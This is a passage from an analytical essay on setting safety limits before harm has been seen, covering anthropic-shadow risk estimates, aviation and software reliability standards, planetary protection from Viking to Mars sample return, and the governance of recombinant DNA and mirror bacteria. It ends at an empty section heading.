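Ćirković and colleagues object to the cosmic-ray argument for another reason. If vacuum decay had destroyed the Earth, nobody would be here to notice, so every observer will find that their planet has survived. They argue that what they call the "anthropic shadow", the set of past disasters that nobody could have lived to observe, makes people underestimate the risk of events that could wipe out all observers.

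Their simplest model has one possible event, such as an enormous volcanic eruption, in a given period. The eruption happens with probability P, and humanity survives it with probability Q. The chance that survivors will find an eruption in their past is:

PQ / (1 − P + PQ)

If the chance of an eruption (P) is 0.5 and the chance that people survive one (Q) is 0.1, then out of 1,000 planets like the Earth, 500 have no eruption and 500 do, and people survive on 50 of those 500. Of the 550 planets with survivors, only 50, or 1 in 11, have an eruption on record. The true chance was 1 in 2, so survivors who relied on the average record would underestimate it by a factor of 5.5. If eruptions always killed everyone, nobody alive would ever find one in their past. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that historical records give no confidence at all about such events.

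Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, accepts the arithmetic but argues that it is the wrong calculation for estimating P from the record we have. It starts with a known P and derives the record that survivors should expect.

For example, suppose survivors look back over 11 such periods and find one eruption. If P is 1/11, the chance of exactly one eruption that humanity survives is:

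11 × (1/11) × (10/11)¹⁰ × 0.1

If P is 1/2, the chance is:

11 × (1/2)¹¹ × 0.1

The record is therefore about 72 times more likely if P is 1/11. The 0.1 chance of surviving the eruption appears in both expressions, so it cancels. People would need extraordinary luck to survive a long time on a planet with frequent, deadly eruptions, so their long survival is evidence that eruptions are rare.

Thomas compares this with a study of diet. A researcher who seeks out ten people aged 100 learns nothing from the fact that none of them died young. If the researcher had picked ten young people at random and all ten had reached 100, that would be good evidence of a healthy diet. Thomas thinks our survival is more like the second study. A Martian who watched the Earth from safety would count its long survival as evidence of low risk, and people on Earth have essentially the same evidence.

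This conclusion partly depends on a disputed question in philosophy. Some philosophers think the number of people who will ever live should affect how likely each of us considers different futures. Thomas holds that we should match our expectations to the known chances, and acknowledges that others disagree. His objection to the one-event model is still strong, because that model never uses survival as evidence about P.

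Avoiding the supposed bias can make little practical difference. Thomas takes the 13.7 billion years without vacuum decay at face value and uses the rule of three to find, with 95 percent confidence, that the average wait for vacuum decay is at least 4.5 billion years. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom used the Earth's late formation to avoid the bias and got 2.5 billion years. Ćirković and colleagues also accept Hut and Rees's point that colliders produce far fewer risky collisions than nature does. Their criticism therefore weakens one argument for collider safety without showing that colliders are dangerous.

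### Why airliners are safe anyway

Airliners are very safe even though nobody can test their critical systems for long enough to prove it in advance. The sociologist John Downer argues in *Rational Accidents* that this safety comes mainly from long service experience with stable designs. Manufacturers change their aircraft slowly, airlines fly them for millions of hours, and investigators learn from crashes what the engineers had missed. A technology cannot become reliable this way if few units exist, their designs vary, or an accident would be intolerable, so Downer doubts that calculations alone can justify similar confidence in it.

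Littlewood and Strigini describe a similar path to high reliability through small improvements, each left in service long enough to build a convincing record. But they warn that strengthening one part of a structure can shift the load to another part that was not designed for it. In some large software systems, another fix eventually becomes as likely to do harm as good.

The Boeing 737 MAX is a good test of Downer's argument. It was based on an aircraft with decades of service, but both its crashes involved newly added software. Downer could reply that past experience did not cover this kind of change. That reply is plausible, but it makes the argument hard to disprove, because after any crash somebody can say the design had changed too much. Littlewood and Strigini point out that engineers have no convincing measure of how similar two software products are.

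Some large changes have also gone well. In 1988, the Airbus A320 introduced airliners to digital fly-by-wire controls, in which computers carry the pilot's commands to the control surfaces, and it went on to build a good safety record. Military aircraft already had such controls, so the change was smaller than it looked, but experience with earlier airliners cannot fully explain the A320's success.

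Decades of flying can show that airliners as a whole are very safe, but they cannot confirm that each critical system meets the one-in-a-billion target. By Littlewood and Strigini's figures, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flies roughly 100 million hours over 30 years. If a critical system never failed in that time, the rule of three would put its failure rate below about 3 in 100 million hours, which is still 30 times the target rate.

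### What a standard can reasonably require

A standard can set a numerical limit on how often a system fails and require tests to show that the system meets it, if the limit is modest. To show that a system fails less than once in 10,000 uses, a company needs about 30,000 realistic trials without a failure. British nuclear guidance from the early 1990s did not let operators assume that safety-critical software failed less often than that. An operator who needed a lower risk had to add separate safety mechanisms.

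*Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) proposes something similar for AI. A public authority would set an acceptable failure probability and define the conditions of use, and a statistical test would check whether the system met the limit. The paper recommends a test that slightly alters the inputs and fits a bell curve to the system's confidence in its most likely wrong answer. On small networks for avoiding aircraft collisions, the test's estimates were within 1 percent of exact calculations. But for very rare failures, the result depends on the far end of the curve, where there may be no data. The test also doesn't cover deliberate attacks.

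The one-in-a-billion aviation target excluded software faults, so it is a weaker precedent than Levy and Perl suggest when they cite it as proof that regulators can verify such thresholds in complex systems. The industry's software standard, DO-178, set no numerical limit on errors, on the grounds that no available method could measure them with enough confidence. Instead, it set requirements for how companies develop and check their software. Levy and Perl report that no commercial crash has been attributed to a failure of software certified this way. But a standard that ensures a program follows its specification can still miss a dangerous specification, as happened with the 737 MAX, whose software did what its designers had specified.

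Rules about good practice are reasonable where nobody can measure the result, provided regulators don't treat compliance as proof of a particular failure rate. IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-critical electronics, recommends statistical testing for the most critical software. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the standard also includes the caveat that such tests can hardly ever demonstrate ultra-high reliability. Littlewood and Strigini complained in 2011 that users of the standard still could not agree on how reliable a system built to it would be.

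Fault trees can support a rule requiring companies to find and fix weak points and to list the failures they assume are independent. The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) recommends stating explicitly what a system will do and under what conditions, which would give reviewers specific claims to challenge. Precursor analysis can justify requiring companies to report specified small failures and to stop operations at a set threshold. When a company relies on expert judgement, a standard can require it to state the experts' confidence and to have outsiders look for errors in the argument.

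Service experience can justify limits on how much a new design changes at once and how quickly its use grows. For example, a regulator might allow ten units for a year before allowing a thousand. This only makes sense if the first serious failure would be survivable, so that regulators could learn from it.

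## What has planetary protection achieved without a known contamination?

Planetary protection means preventing spacecraft from carrying life between worlds. Forward contamination is carrying microbes from Earth to another world, and back contamination is bringing organisms from elsewhere to Earth. Spacecraft have certainly carried Earth microbes to the Moon and Mars, but nobody has found any growing there or discovered extraterrestrial life anywhere.

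Forward contamination could ruin the search for life, because scientists who found a bacterium on Mars would have to rule out that a spacecraft had brought it from Earth. Back contamination could harm life on Earth. Most scientists think this is very unlikely, but in the worst case people would not survive the first accident to learn from it.

### From a warning to a treaty

According to Gizmodo's *Biologists Want NASA to Build a Quarantine Lab for Alien Germs*, international concern about contamination began nearly two years before NASA was founded in 1958. It grew after the Soviet Union launched the first satellite in October 1957. The American geneticist Joshua Lederberg warned colleagues that a probe could spread bacteria on another world before anyone had looked for life there. In February 1958, the US National Academy of Sciences urged scientists to plan early space missions so that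 they would not spoil later research. The international council of scientific unions set up a committee on contamination that year, and in October it founded COSPAR, the Committee on Space Research, which took over the subject.

These scientists had no accident in space to study, but they knew what had happened when European explorers carried measles and smallpox to people with no immunity. *Moon Rocks and Moon Germs* (Carter, 2001) describes a 1962 warning from the astronomer Carl Sagan that lunar explorers might bring back organisms able to destroy life on Earth.

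In 1964 COSPAR recommended that a lander have less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of carrying even one living organism. Article IX of the 1967 Outer Space Treaty made the general aim binding by requiring countries to explore other worlds "so as to avoid their harmful contamination", and to avoid harming the Earth's environment with material from space. The treaty doesn't define harmful contamination or set any limits.

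The limits come from COSPAR's policy, which COSPAR (2026) describes as a voluntary standard that is not legally binding. The panel that maintains the policy is made up of space agency representatives, who hold about half the seats, and independent scientists. Like the manufacturers on ASME's boiler committee, the agencies help write the rules they are supposed to follow.

### How many microbes can a spacecraft carry?

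Sagan and the physicist Sidney Coleman set out a way to calculate the limit in *Spacecraft Sterilization Standards and Contamination of Mars* (1965). They started with the chance of contaminating Mars that scientists would accept over the whole period of exploration, and worked back to how clean each spacecraft had to be. In the form that engineers later used, the chance that one mission contaminates a planet is roughly:

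P = N × S × A × R × G

- *N* is the number of microbes on the spacecraft before launch.
- *S* is the share that survive the flight and landing.
- *A* is the chance that the spacecraft reaches the surface, which is 1 for a lander that arrives as planned.
- *R* is the chance that a surviving microbe escapes from the spacecraft into the environment.
- *G* is the chance that an escaped microbe grows and multiplies.

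COSPAR's general guideline is a chance of contamination of no more than 1 in 1,000 during the period of biological exploration. If scientists expect ten landers in that period, each can have a 1 in 10,000 chance. Suppose that one microbe in ten survives the journey, one survivor in 100 escapes, and one escaped microbe in a million grows. The limit is then:

N = 10⁻⁴ / (0.1 × 1 × 0.01 × 10⁻⁶) = 100,000 microbes

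If one escaped microbe in 100 could grow, the limit would be only ten. The limit therefore depends heavily on *G*, the value scientists know least about. NASA used one in a million for its Viking missions. After Viking found a cold, dry and chemically hostile surface, a National Research Council committee put *G* at less than one in ten billion for the top few centimetres of soil outside the polar regions. In the example, that value would raise the limit to a billion microbes.

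### Baking the Viking landers

NASA launched the two Viking landers in 1975 to look for living microbes in Martian soil. Technicians assembled them in cleanrooms and measured contamination by counting bacterial spores, a dormant form that is unusually hard to kill. They found about 160 spores per square metre on the first lander and 97 on the second.

They then sealed each lander in a protective shell and baked it at about 112°C for roughly 30 hours. Dry heat kills about the same share of the remaining spores in each period of equal length. If one period kills 90 percent, four periods will reduce 300,000 spores to 30. Engineers calculated the final number instead of counting it because opening the shell could have let in more microbes.

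Viking cost about $1 billion, and planetary protection is commonly estimated to account for about a tenth of that. Such estimates are rough because every component had to survive heat sterilisation, and parts that engineers chose for this reason might have been useful anyway. Sterilisation may also have contributed to failures on earlier missions. Engineers suspected that heat had damaged electronics on the Ranger lunar probes in the early 1960s, and NASA stopped baking spacecraft bound for the Moon.

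Cleaning left some doubt about Viking's results. The landers detected two chlorinated compounds, which the mission's scientists attributed to cleaning solvents from Earth. In 2008 another lander found perchlorate, a salt containing chlorine, in Martian soil. Other scientists then argued that heating perchlorate with organic matter from Mars could have produced the same compounds.

### Categories instead of one formula

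In 1984 COSPAR moved away from requiring a probability calculation for every mission. Its rules now depend mainly on where a spacecraft is going and what it will do there.

| Category | Typical missions | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| I | Any mission to Io or certain asteroids | Basic documentation |
| II | Missions to Venus, the Moon or most comets | Documentation, including a list of organic materials for some Moon landings |
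| III | Flybys and orbiters of Mars or icy worlds | Cleanrooms and a low chance of an accidental crash, or a cleaner spacecraft |
| IV | Landers on Mars or icy worlds | Limits on microbes |
| V | Missions that return samples | Containment if the samples might hold life |

An ordinary Mars lander may carry up to 500,000 spores. Its surfaces may hold up to 300,000 of these, at an average of no more than 300 per square metre. If the lander will look for living organisms or enter a region where Earth microbes might grow, the surface limit is 30 spores for the whole lander or for the relevant parts. The 30 is still calculated, as it was for Viking.

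The spore count is only an indicator of how many microbes are aboard. Laboratories heat each sample to 80°C for 15 minutes and count what grows on a culture plate over three days. Many microbes die in that test or never grow on the plate. The count is still useful because different laboratories can repeat it and compare results.

These rules protect research for a limited time. For Mars, COSPAR sets this period of biological exploration at 50 years from a spacecraft's launch. COSPAR says its policy does not protect other worlds for their own sake.

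### The Apollo quarantine

The Apollo programme had to isolate returning astronauts as well as spacecraft and rocks. In 1964 American scientists and officials concluded that no procedure could remove every organism from a returning spacecraft. They hoped to delay the escape of any organisms until scientists had developed a countermeasure. NASA built the Lunar Receiving Laboratory in Houston and planned to quarantine the astronauts for three weeks.

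The laboratory's purposes conflicted. Geologists wanted higher air pressure inside so that air would flow away from the rocks and keep them clean. Biologists wanted lower pressure so that air would flow inwards and keep lunar microbes from escaping. The laboratory adopted lower pressure, but in December 1968 inspectors found 140 deficiencies. In a simulation the following March, containment failed in every laboratory in the building.

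The environmental historian Dagomar Degroot (2023) used archival records to study the quarantine. His paper in the history journal *Isis* describes sterilising equipment and sealed glove boxes that cracked, leaked or flooded. Deccan Herald reports that 24 workers were exposed to lunar material in the weeks after Apollo 11 returned in July 1969, and that NASA largely hid the failures from the public.

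The plan also had gaps that better equipment could not have fixed. NASA had intended to keep the capsule sealed until a ship picked it up, but dropped that idea because the astronauts might suffocate or drown. Instead, the capsule let in outside air on the way down, and the crew got out at sea. If an astronaut had become seriously ill, doctors could have broken quarantine to move him to a hospital, just as the evidence of infection appeared.

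NASA had a reasonable argument for putting the crew first, because drowning was a known danger and dangerous life on the Moon was improbable. It had less excuse for assuring the public that it had taken every precaution. Degroot found that officials knew the quarantine probably wouldn't protect the Earth if lunar germs existed, according to History News Network's *Science Historian*. He concludes that the quarantine looked like a success "only because it was not needed". NASA stopped quarantining returning crews after Apollo 14 in 1971.

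### Drill bits and tardigrades

Later breaches were smaller. In 2011, before the Curiosity rover left for Mars, engineers opened a box of sterile drill bits and fitted one to the drill without first consulting NASA's planetary protection officer, Catharine Conley. NASA then reclassified the mission, which meant the rover had to avoid places where Earth microbes might grow.

In April 2019 the private Israeli lander Beresheet crashed on the Moon. Several months later the Arch Mission Foundation, an American non-profit, disclosed that its archive aboard the lander contained thousands of dried tardigrades, microscopic animals that can survive for years without water. The foundation's founder said he had not told the lander's owner about them.

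The tardigrades aboard Beresheet probably did no harm. In 2021 Alejandra Traspas and Mark Burchell fired frozen tardigrades from a gas gun and found that none survived impacts above about 0.9 kilometres per second, which is close to the lander's probable speed when it hit the Moon. Any survivors would have had no liquid water. COSPAR also sets no limit on microbes for the Moon, so the lander did not exceed one.

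The case does show a weakness in supervision. Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty requires countries to authorise and supervise their companies' activities in space, but a government that relies on a company's list of what is aboard cannot supervise cargo the company itself doesn't know about.

### Bringing samples back from Mars

COSPAR classifies every sample return from Mars as a "restricted Earth return". The spacecraft must not crash destructively on Earth, and anything that touched Mars must be sterilised or sealed in. Scientists must sterilise the samples, or test them for life and biological hazards, before distributing any. If the container appears to have failed in space and ground controllers can't sterilise the samples, the spacecraft must not return.

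The policy gives no acceptable probability of a leak. The usual engineering target is less than one in a million. In 2012 a European Science Foundation panel endorsed that target for the release of a single unsterilised particle at least 0.01 micrometres across. The panel based this size on the smallest known viruses and virus-like particles that carry genes between bacteria. The one-in-a-million figure reflects the level of risk that societies usually accept, not an estimate of how dangerous Martian life would be, for which there are no data.

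Engineers would need about three million Mars sample returns without a leak to prove by testing that the chance of a leak is below one in a million, according to the rule of three. So they calculate the chance from the reliability of seals, parachutes and other parts. The target is stricter than it sounds, because most escaped particles would be harmless dust even if Mars had life.

Rocks knocked off Mars by asteroid impacts have been falling to Earth for billions of years without any known harm, and some scientists think this already tests whether Martian material is dangerous. Their argument resembles the cosmic-ray argument for the safety of particle colliders. However, a typical Martian meteorite is exposed to radiation in space for a very long time, whereas a spacecraft would bring its samples back quickly and protect them on the way. COSPAR accepts a comparable natural flow of material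 to Earth as sufficient reason not to require containment for samples from asteroids and other small bodies, but not for samples from Mars.

### Who will return the first samples?

NASA's Perseverance rover has been collecting samples since it landed in 2021, but NASA has no approved mission to fetch them. The estimated cost of its plan with the European Space Agency reached $11 billion, and the samples might not have returned until 2040, according to Live Science's *NASA's Mars Sample Return is dead*. Congress ended support for that programme in January 2026. Smith (2026), in *NASA Looking for New Ways to Return Perseverance Samples From Mars*, reports that a team will start a year-long study of alternatives in January 2027. Anderson (2026), in *Mars Sample Return*, says the final report is due in the winter of 2027–28.

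China may therefore be the first to return samples from Mars. It plans to launch Tianwen-3 around 2028 and return the samples around 2031. Scientific American's *How China Could Win the Race to Return Rocks from Mars* gives the planned sample mass as at least 500 grams. The mission had entered prototype development by September 2026, according to *Tianwen-3 mission enters prototype phase, prioritizing search for Martian life traces* (Deng, 2026).

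China has adopted COSPAR's approach. *China's Mars Sample Return Mission* (2026), a presentation to COSPAR by the Lunar Exploration and Space Engineering Center, classifies Tianwen-3 as a restricted return and describes a national standard based on COSPAR's policy. China will build a laboratory in Hefei to open, test and sterilise the samples, according to Xinhua's *China to build planetary protection lab for Mars sample-return mission* (2026).

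Chinese researchers have also proposed four points at which the mission should stop unless its protections are shown to work: before it leaves Earth, before it leaves Mars, before it re-enters the atmosphere and before samples leave quarantine. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, considers this serious preparation, but points out that nobody outside the programme knows who will carry out the reviews or whether China will publish them. COSPAR can advise a country that asks, but it has no inspectors, and each country certifies its own compliance. The Apollo quarantine is a good reason to want outside reviewers who can delay a mission.

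### Is Mars overprotected?

Alberto Fairén and Dirk Schulze-Makuch argued in *The Overprotection of Mars* (2013) that the forward contamination rules were making exploration harder for little benefit. Meteorites have probably carried Earth microbes to Mars, and spacecraft certainly have. Any of those microbes that can live on Mars are probably already there, and a few more of the ones that can't will make no difference. Fairén and Schulze-Makuch also thought that strict cleaning made missions to search for life more expensive, and that scientists could use genetic methods to recognise microbes from Earth.

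Conley and John Rummel, her predecessor at NASA, defended the rules in *Appropriate Protection of Mars* (2013). They argued that contamination could confuse the search for Martian life and that sensible protection supports exploration. Scientists looking for faint traces of life need very clean instruments anyway, so dropping the rules would save only part of the cost of cleaning.

The meteorite argument is weakest for the cases where protection matters most. Even if microbes reached one part of Mars billions of years ago, they may never have reached a pocket of salty water that a rover could now contaminate. An old transfer also doesn't help a scientist who finds bacteria on a drill work out where they came from. Genetic tests could identify a familiar species, but if life on the two planets shares an ancestor, it could be hard to tell a Martian microbe from an unknown one from Earth.

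Fairén and Schulze-Makuch are more convincing when they argue that the rules hinder the search for life. The strictest limits apply to missions that look for living organisms or visit the places most likely to have them, which gives agencies a reason to choose safer, less interesting landing sites. No lander since Viking has carried experiments designed to detect living microbes, though tight budgets and Viking's confusing results also help explain this.

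### What would it mean for the rules to work?

The lack of any known contamination is very weak evidence that the rules work. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that the rules kept the chance of contaminating Mars to 1 in 1,000, or that they did nothing and the chance was 1 in 20. If contamination would always be noticed, finding none should raise their confidence in the rules from 50 percent to about 51 percent. If only one contamination in ten would be noticed, their confidence should barely change.

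Nobody is checking the soil beneath old landers for bacteria, so contamination could easily go unnoticed. It could be just as hard to tell whether the precautions have worked. If nothing from Earth can grow on Mars, dirty spacecraft would have left it equally free of life, although they could still have spoiled measurements.

It is easier to judge whether people followed the rules and whether the measures worked as designed. Viking's technicians measured how many spores were on each lander and knew how quickly heat killed them. At the Lunar Receiving Laboratory, leaks showed that containment had failed, even though there was nothing dangerous to contain. By these criteria, Viking succeeded and the Apollo quarantine failed, though neither led to any known contamination.

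The rules also gave later missions a common starting point. China did not have to invent a system for Tianwen-3, and other countries can compare its plans with a published standard. Planetary protection has produced cleaner spacecraft and an agreed way to plan missions, but nobody knows whether it has prevented a disaster.

### Why was agreement possible?

In 1967 only the United States and the Soviet Union could send spacecraft to other planets, so a workable rule needed the cooperation of very few organisations. Even in 2024, NASA's *Restructured COSPAR Planetary Protection Policy Recently Released* listed only twelve agencies and scientific bodies that had reviewed the new policy. The treaty's vague wording also helped, because governments could accept its aim without first agreeing on how many spores to allow.

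Many of the scientists who wanted the rules also had a direct interest in clean data, since a biologist who sends a dirty instrument to Mars may ruin the experiment. A chemical company, by contrast, may save money by leaving out a safety system. Scientists and NASA had less of an interest in preventing back contamination, the contamination of Earth by material brought back from space. During Apollo, many geologists resented precautions that made it harder to study the rocks, and NASA was racing to reach the Moon before the Soviet Union.

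Costs were usually modest because the strictest rules covered few missions. Missions to Venus need mostly paperwork, and ordinary Mars landers don't have to be heat-sterilized as the Viking landers were. But costs are still disputed, and in January 2026 the European Space Agency gave COSPAR's panel a presentation on whether planetary protection is expensive.

These conditions are now weaker. *Planetary Protection & Biosafety* (2026) attributes growing attention to planetary protection to new spacefaring nations and private companies. Companies that want to send people to Mars may care less about clean data than the scientists who wrote the rules. Crewed missions will also be much harder to keep clean, because astronauts can't be sterilised. COSPAR insists that the goals should not be relaxed for crewed missions, but accepts that a crew working on the surface can't keep everything inside a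 closed system.

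## What did biologists achieve by setting limits before any harm?

Recombinant DNA is DNA made by joining pieces from different organisms. In the early 1970s biologists learned to use enzymes that cut DNA at particular sequences. The cuts often leave short loose ends, which stick to any other piece of DNA with matching ends. Biologists could splice a foreign gene into a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that a bacterium copies along with its own, and put the plasmid into the bacterium *Escherichia coli*. As the bacteria multiplied, they copied the foreign gene too. *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, a letter in Science in July 1974, gives the example of frog DNA that *E. coli* had copied and used to make RNA.

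*E. coli* was the obvious choice because it grew easily and biologists had worked with it for decades. Invention & Technology's *The DNA Dilemma* suggests that biologists understood it better than any other species, including humans. But it lives in the human gut. In 1971 the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters into *E. coli*. Colleagues asked what would happen if the bacteria escaped and carried the virus's genes into people's intestines, and Berg postponed the experiment. Laboratory staff had caught infections from ordinary microbes, but nobody had fallen ill from recombinant DNA.

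### The pause and the Asilomar meeting

In April 1974 Berg met a small group of scientists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and *Science* published their letter that July. According to Time's *Doomsday*, they asked researchers to stop experiments with animal tumour viruses and experiments that would make bacteria more toxic or more resistant to drugs. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* calls this the first voluntary moratorium in science and reports that everyone observed it.

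The pause was meant to last until an international meeting could assess the hazards. That meeting took place in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre in California. Between 134 and 150 scientists attended, depending on the count, along with lawyers and journalists. Equally eminent scientists argued on both sides. In *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* (Ornes, 2026), the historian Luis Campos says that participants didn't start establishing guidelines until the lawyers mentioned liability.

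Biologists at the Asilomar conference agreed almost unanimously that every experiment needed adequate physical and biological containment. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) set out the agreed principles. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, turned them into detailed guidelines in June 1976.

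### Matching containment to the feared risk

Physical containment keeps organisms inside the laboratory. The NIH guidelines had four levels, from P1, which was ordinary good practice, to P4, which required an isolated laboratory with airlocks and sealed cabinets. Biological containment uses organisms that are unlikely to survive if they get out. Level EK1 was a standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* called K-12. EK2 was a weakened strain in which the foreign DNA should survive outside the laboratory in no more than one bacterium in 100 million. EK3 was an EK2 strain whose weakness had been confirmed by tests in animals.

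| DNA put into *E. coli* | Containment required in 1976 |
|---|---|
| Random fragments from harmless bacteria that already swap genes with *E. coli* | P1 and EK1 |
| Random fragments from birds or most mammals | P3 and EK2 |
| Random fragments from humans or other primates | P3 and EK3, or P4 and EK2 |
| Most animal viruses | P3 and EK3, or P4 and EK2 |
| Genes for powerful toxins | Banned |

A litre of dense culture holds about a trillion bacteria, so even if only one in 100 million survived, a one-litre spill could leave 10,000 alive. This is a good reason to combine physical and biological containment. NIH also generally limited cultures to ten litres.

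The guidelines were compulsory only for researchers with NIH funding, although other federal agencies adopted them. Private companies could ignore them. Congress considered bills to cover everyone but passed none. The city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, home to Harvard and MIT, halted the riskier experiments in 1976 and set up a review board of ordinary residents. In 1977 the council made the NIH rules, with some additions, compulsory for everyone in the city.

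### How the limits came off

Evidence soon suggested that the rules were stricter than necessary. British volunteers swallowed K-12, and it disappeared from their guts within days. At a 1977 meeting in Falmouth, Massachusetts, specialists in infectious disease concluded that adding foreign DNA was very unlikely to turn K-12 into an epidemic strain. That year, biologists also discovered that many animal genes contain interruptions that bacteria cannot remove, so a random animal gene would seldom make a working protein in *E. coli*.

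Malcolm Martin, Wallace Rowe and colleagues then tested the original fear. In a P4 laboratory, they put the complete DNA of polyoma, a virus that causes tumours in rodents, into weakened *E. coli*. Polyoma infects mice at very low doses, so mice were a sensitive test. The team fed the bacteria to mice or injected them, and no mice became infected. They also put two copies of the viral DNA, joined end to end, into a virus that attacks bacteria. Injecting this virus did infect some mice with polyoma, though far less readily than injecting polyoma itself.

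Critics objected that the tests covered one virus in one kind of animal, and that the infections with the double copy showed a real risk. That risk was small, because anyone working with polyoma itself already handled something more infectious. The results were published in 1979, after NIH had decided on the first major relaxation of its guidelines, so they can't have been the main reason for it. By the early 1980s, most experiments with K-12 were exempt from the guidelines.

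### A success or a narrow bargain?

Defenders of Asilomar can point out that scientists stopped work they were already able to do, set strict limits and loosened them as they learned more. The pause lasted months, and in 1982 American patients could buy human insulin made by bacteria. NIH could revise its guidelines without a new law, which made mistakes easy to correct. But nobody can say that the limits prevented an outbreak, since later evidence suggests that most of the experiments were safe anyway.

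Others see a narrow bargain in which scientists regulated themselves before anybody else could. The organisers chose whom to invite and left biological weapons and genetically altering people off the agenda. Campos told Ornes that the discussion was mostly technical and left out who would be affected. Omitting misuse was serious because the Soviet Union was setting up a secret programme at about this time to apply the new genetics to weapons, and no rule about laboratory accidents would have stopped it.

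Both accounts are accurate, and the narrow agenda probably helped the meeting succeed. The participants could agree on containment in a few days because they all knew how laboratories worked. They could hardly have settled what states might do with the technique. The example of the Cambridge review board suggests that ordinary residents could have taken part without stopping the research.

### What a mirror bacterium would be

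The same difficulty has returned with mirror bacteria, which nobody has made. Many biological molecules are chiral, meaning that they differ from their mirror image as a left hand differs from a right. Life on Earth uses left-handed amino acids to build proteins and right-handed building blocks for DNA and RNA. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite form of each. It can't evolve from existing life, because evolution works in small steps and all these molecules would have to be reversed at once.

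In its own surroundings, a mirror bacterium would work like an ordinary one. It couldn't use many natural nutrients, but Adamala, Agashe and colleagues point out in *Confronting risks of mirror life* (2024) that *E. coli* can grow on nutrients with no handedness, and that these exist in nature and inside animals.

The danger is that other organisms might be unable to fight off mirror bacteria. Immune cells recognise bacteria with chiral receptors, which fit molecules of one handedness much as a glove fits only one hand. The cells then cut up bacterial proteins and display the pieces, which helps the body make antibodies. In experiments, mirror proteins resisted this cutting and did not reliably trigger antibodies. Bacteria regularly leak through the skin and gut of healthy animals, whose immune systems clear them, but mirror bacteria might keep multiplying. The viruses that kill ordinary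 bacteria could not infect them, and most antibiotics would fail.

The immunologist Timothy Hand was not worried at first, because mammals can make antibodies against almost any shape. Ornes reports that he changed his mind when he considered the earlier steps of an immune response, because an immune system that never detects the bacterium may not start making antibodies.

### The warning of December 2024

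In February 2019 about 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists met in Virginia to suggest projects for the US National Science Foundation, and mirror bacteria were among their favourites. No immunologist attended. One participant, Kate Adamala, shared a grant for early work on the idea. By 2024 she and several others who had wanted to build mirror life had concluded that nobody should build it. Consulting specialists in infection had made the project look much more dangerous, whereas in the 1970s it had made recombinant DNA look safer.

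Adamala and 37 colleagues published their warning about mirror bacteria in Science, with a 299-page technical report. They could not rule out that the bacteria would cause lethal infections in a large share of plant and animal species, including humans. They recommended banning research that aims to create mirror bacteria and preventing anyone from making a complete mirror genome or a complete set of mirror proteins. They also recommended that research continue on individual mirror molecules, which could be used to make long-lasting drugs.

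COSPAR would let samples from Mars into a sealed laboratory, but Adamala and colleagues oppose creating even a contained mirror bacterium, because laboratories have accidents. Scientists could make the bacterium depend on an artificial nutrient, a modern version of EK2, but others could engineer that dependence away or use the same method to make a bacterium without it.

Ting Zhu, whose laboratory in China makes mirror molecules, answered in Nature in September 2025 that his group had taken nearly four years to make one mirror protein fragment of about 470 amino acids (Zhu, 2025). The group had been trying since 2016 to build a simplified mirror version of the ribosome, which makes proteins, and was still years away. A mirror cell would need hundreds to thousands of components, many of which biologists have not yet characterised.

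Zhu also questions how well a mirror bacterium would evade the immune system. Bacteria carry complex sugars called glycans, which vary more in handedness than proteins do and might provoke a stronger immune response than mirror proteins alone. Andrew Ellington, a biotechnologist in Texas, expects mirror bacteria to compete poorly with natural ones, according to Scientific American's *Creating 'Mirror Life' Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*.

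The technical difficulties are a reason to expect a long wait, but they are weak evidence about what would happen afterwards. The objections about glycans and competition matter more, because both factors could make the organism less dangerous. Both sides have interests at stake. Restrictions could affect Zhu's work on ribosomes, and a philanthropic funder of research on catastrophic biological risks supported some of the early research behind the warning. But the scientists who gave up a project they had wanted to pursue had little to gain by exaggerating the danger.

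### How far away is it?

Adamala and colleagues put the capability at least a decade away. WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) gives the same figure in nearly the same words, so it is not independent confirmation. Glickstein's *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (2026) gives 10 to 30 years, as do two of the warning's authors in Think Global Health. The two authors add that, to their knowledge, all work aimed at mirror bacteria has stopped.

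Since then, most progress has been on ordinary cells. In 2026, researchers at the University of Minnesota reported assembling SpudCell from non-living components. It copied its own genome, grew and divided for a few generations, though The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* does not classify it as alive.

Zhu would treat the first self-replicating cell that scientists assemble from ordinary biological parts as a checkpoint, and thinks there would still be time to write rules after it. SpudCell falls short of that, but it suggests the checkpoint may be closer than it looked in 2025. RAND takes the opposite view in a strategy described in Homeland Security Newswire's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, arguing that there will be few reliable warning signs and that the first successful experiment may also be the point at which containment becomes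 impossible.

### Meetings, recommendations and one funding ban

The warning led to a series of meetings. British officials held a roundtable in January 2025, where participants distinguished mirror components from anything able to copy itself, according to the UK government's *Mirror life*. A meeting for Asilomar's fiftieth anniversary produced an appeal about mirror life, according to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*. Scientists and policymakers also met in Paris and Manchester in 2025 and in Singapore in September 2026.

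UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee has called for a precautionary global moratorium, and the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation has said it will not fund research leading to a mirror microbe. In March 2026 the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Mirror Life* recommended a global forum to agree on "red lines", but none of these three steps binds a government.

The firmest rule so far is in the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, issued on 20 July 2026, which bans federal funding for the creation of mirror organisms. The ban appears in a footnote to the definition of dangerous research. Institutions that take federal money must also report any such work they do with private funds, but those that take none are only "strongly encouraged" to apply similar oversight. According to the policy, stopping all such work would require a new law. The United States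 is still relying mainly on its control of research funding, as it did with the NIH guidelines fifty years earlier.

### Why the polyoma test has no equivalent

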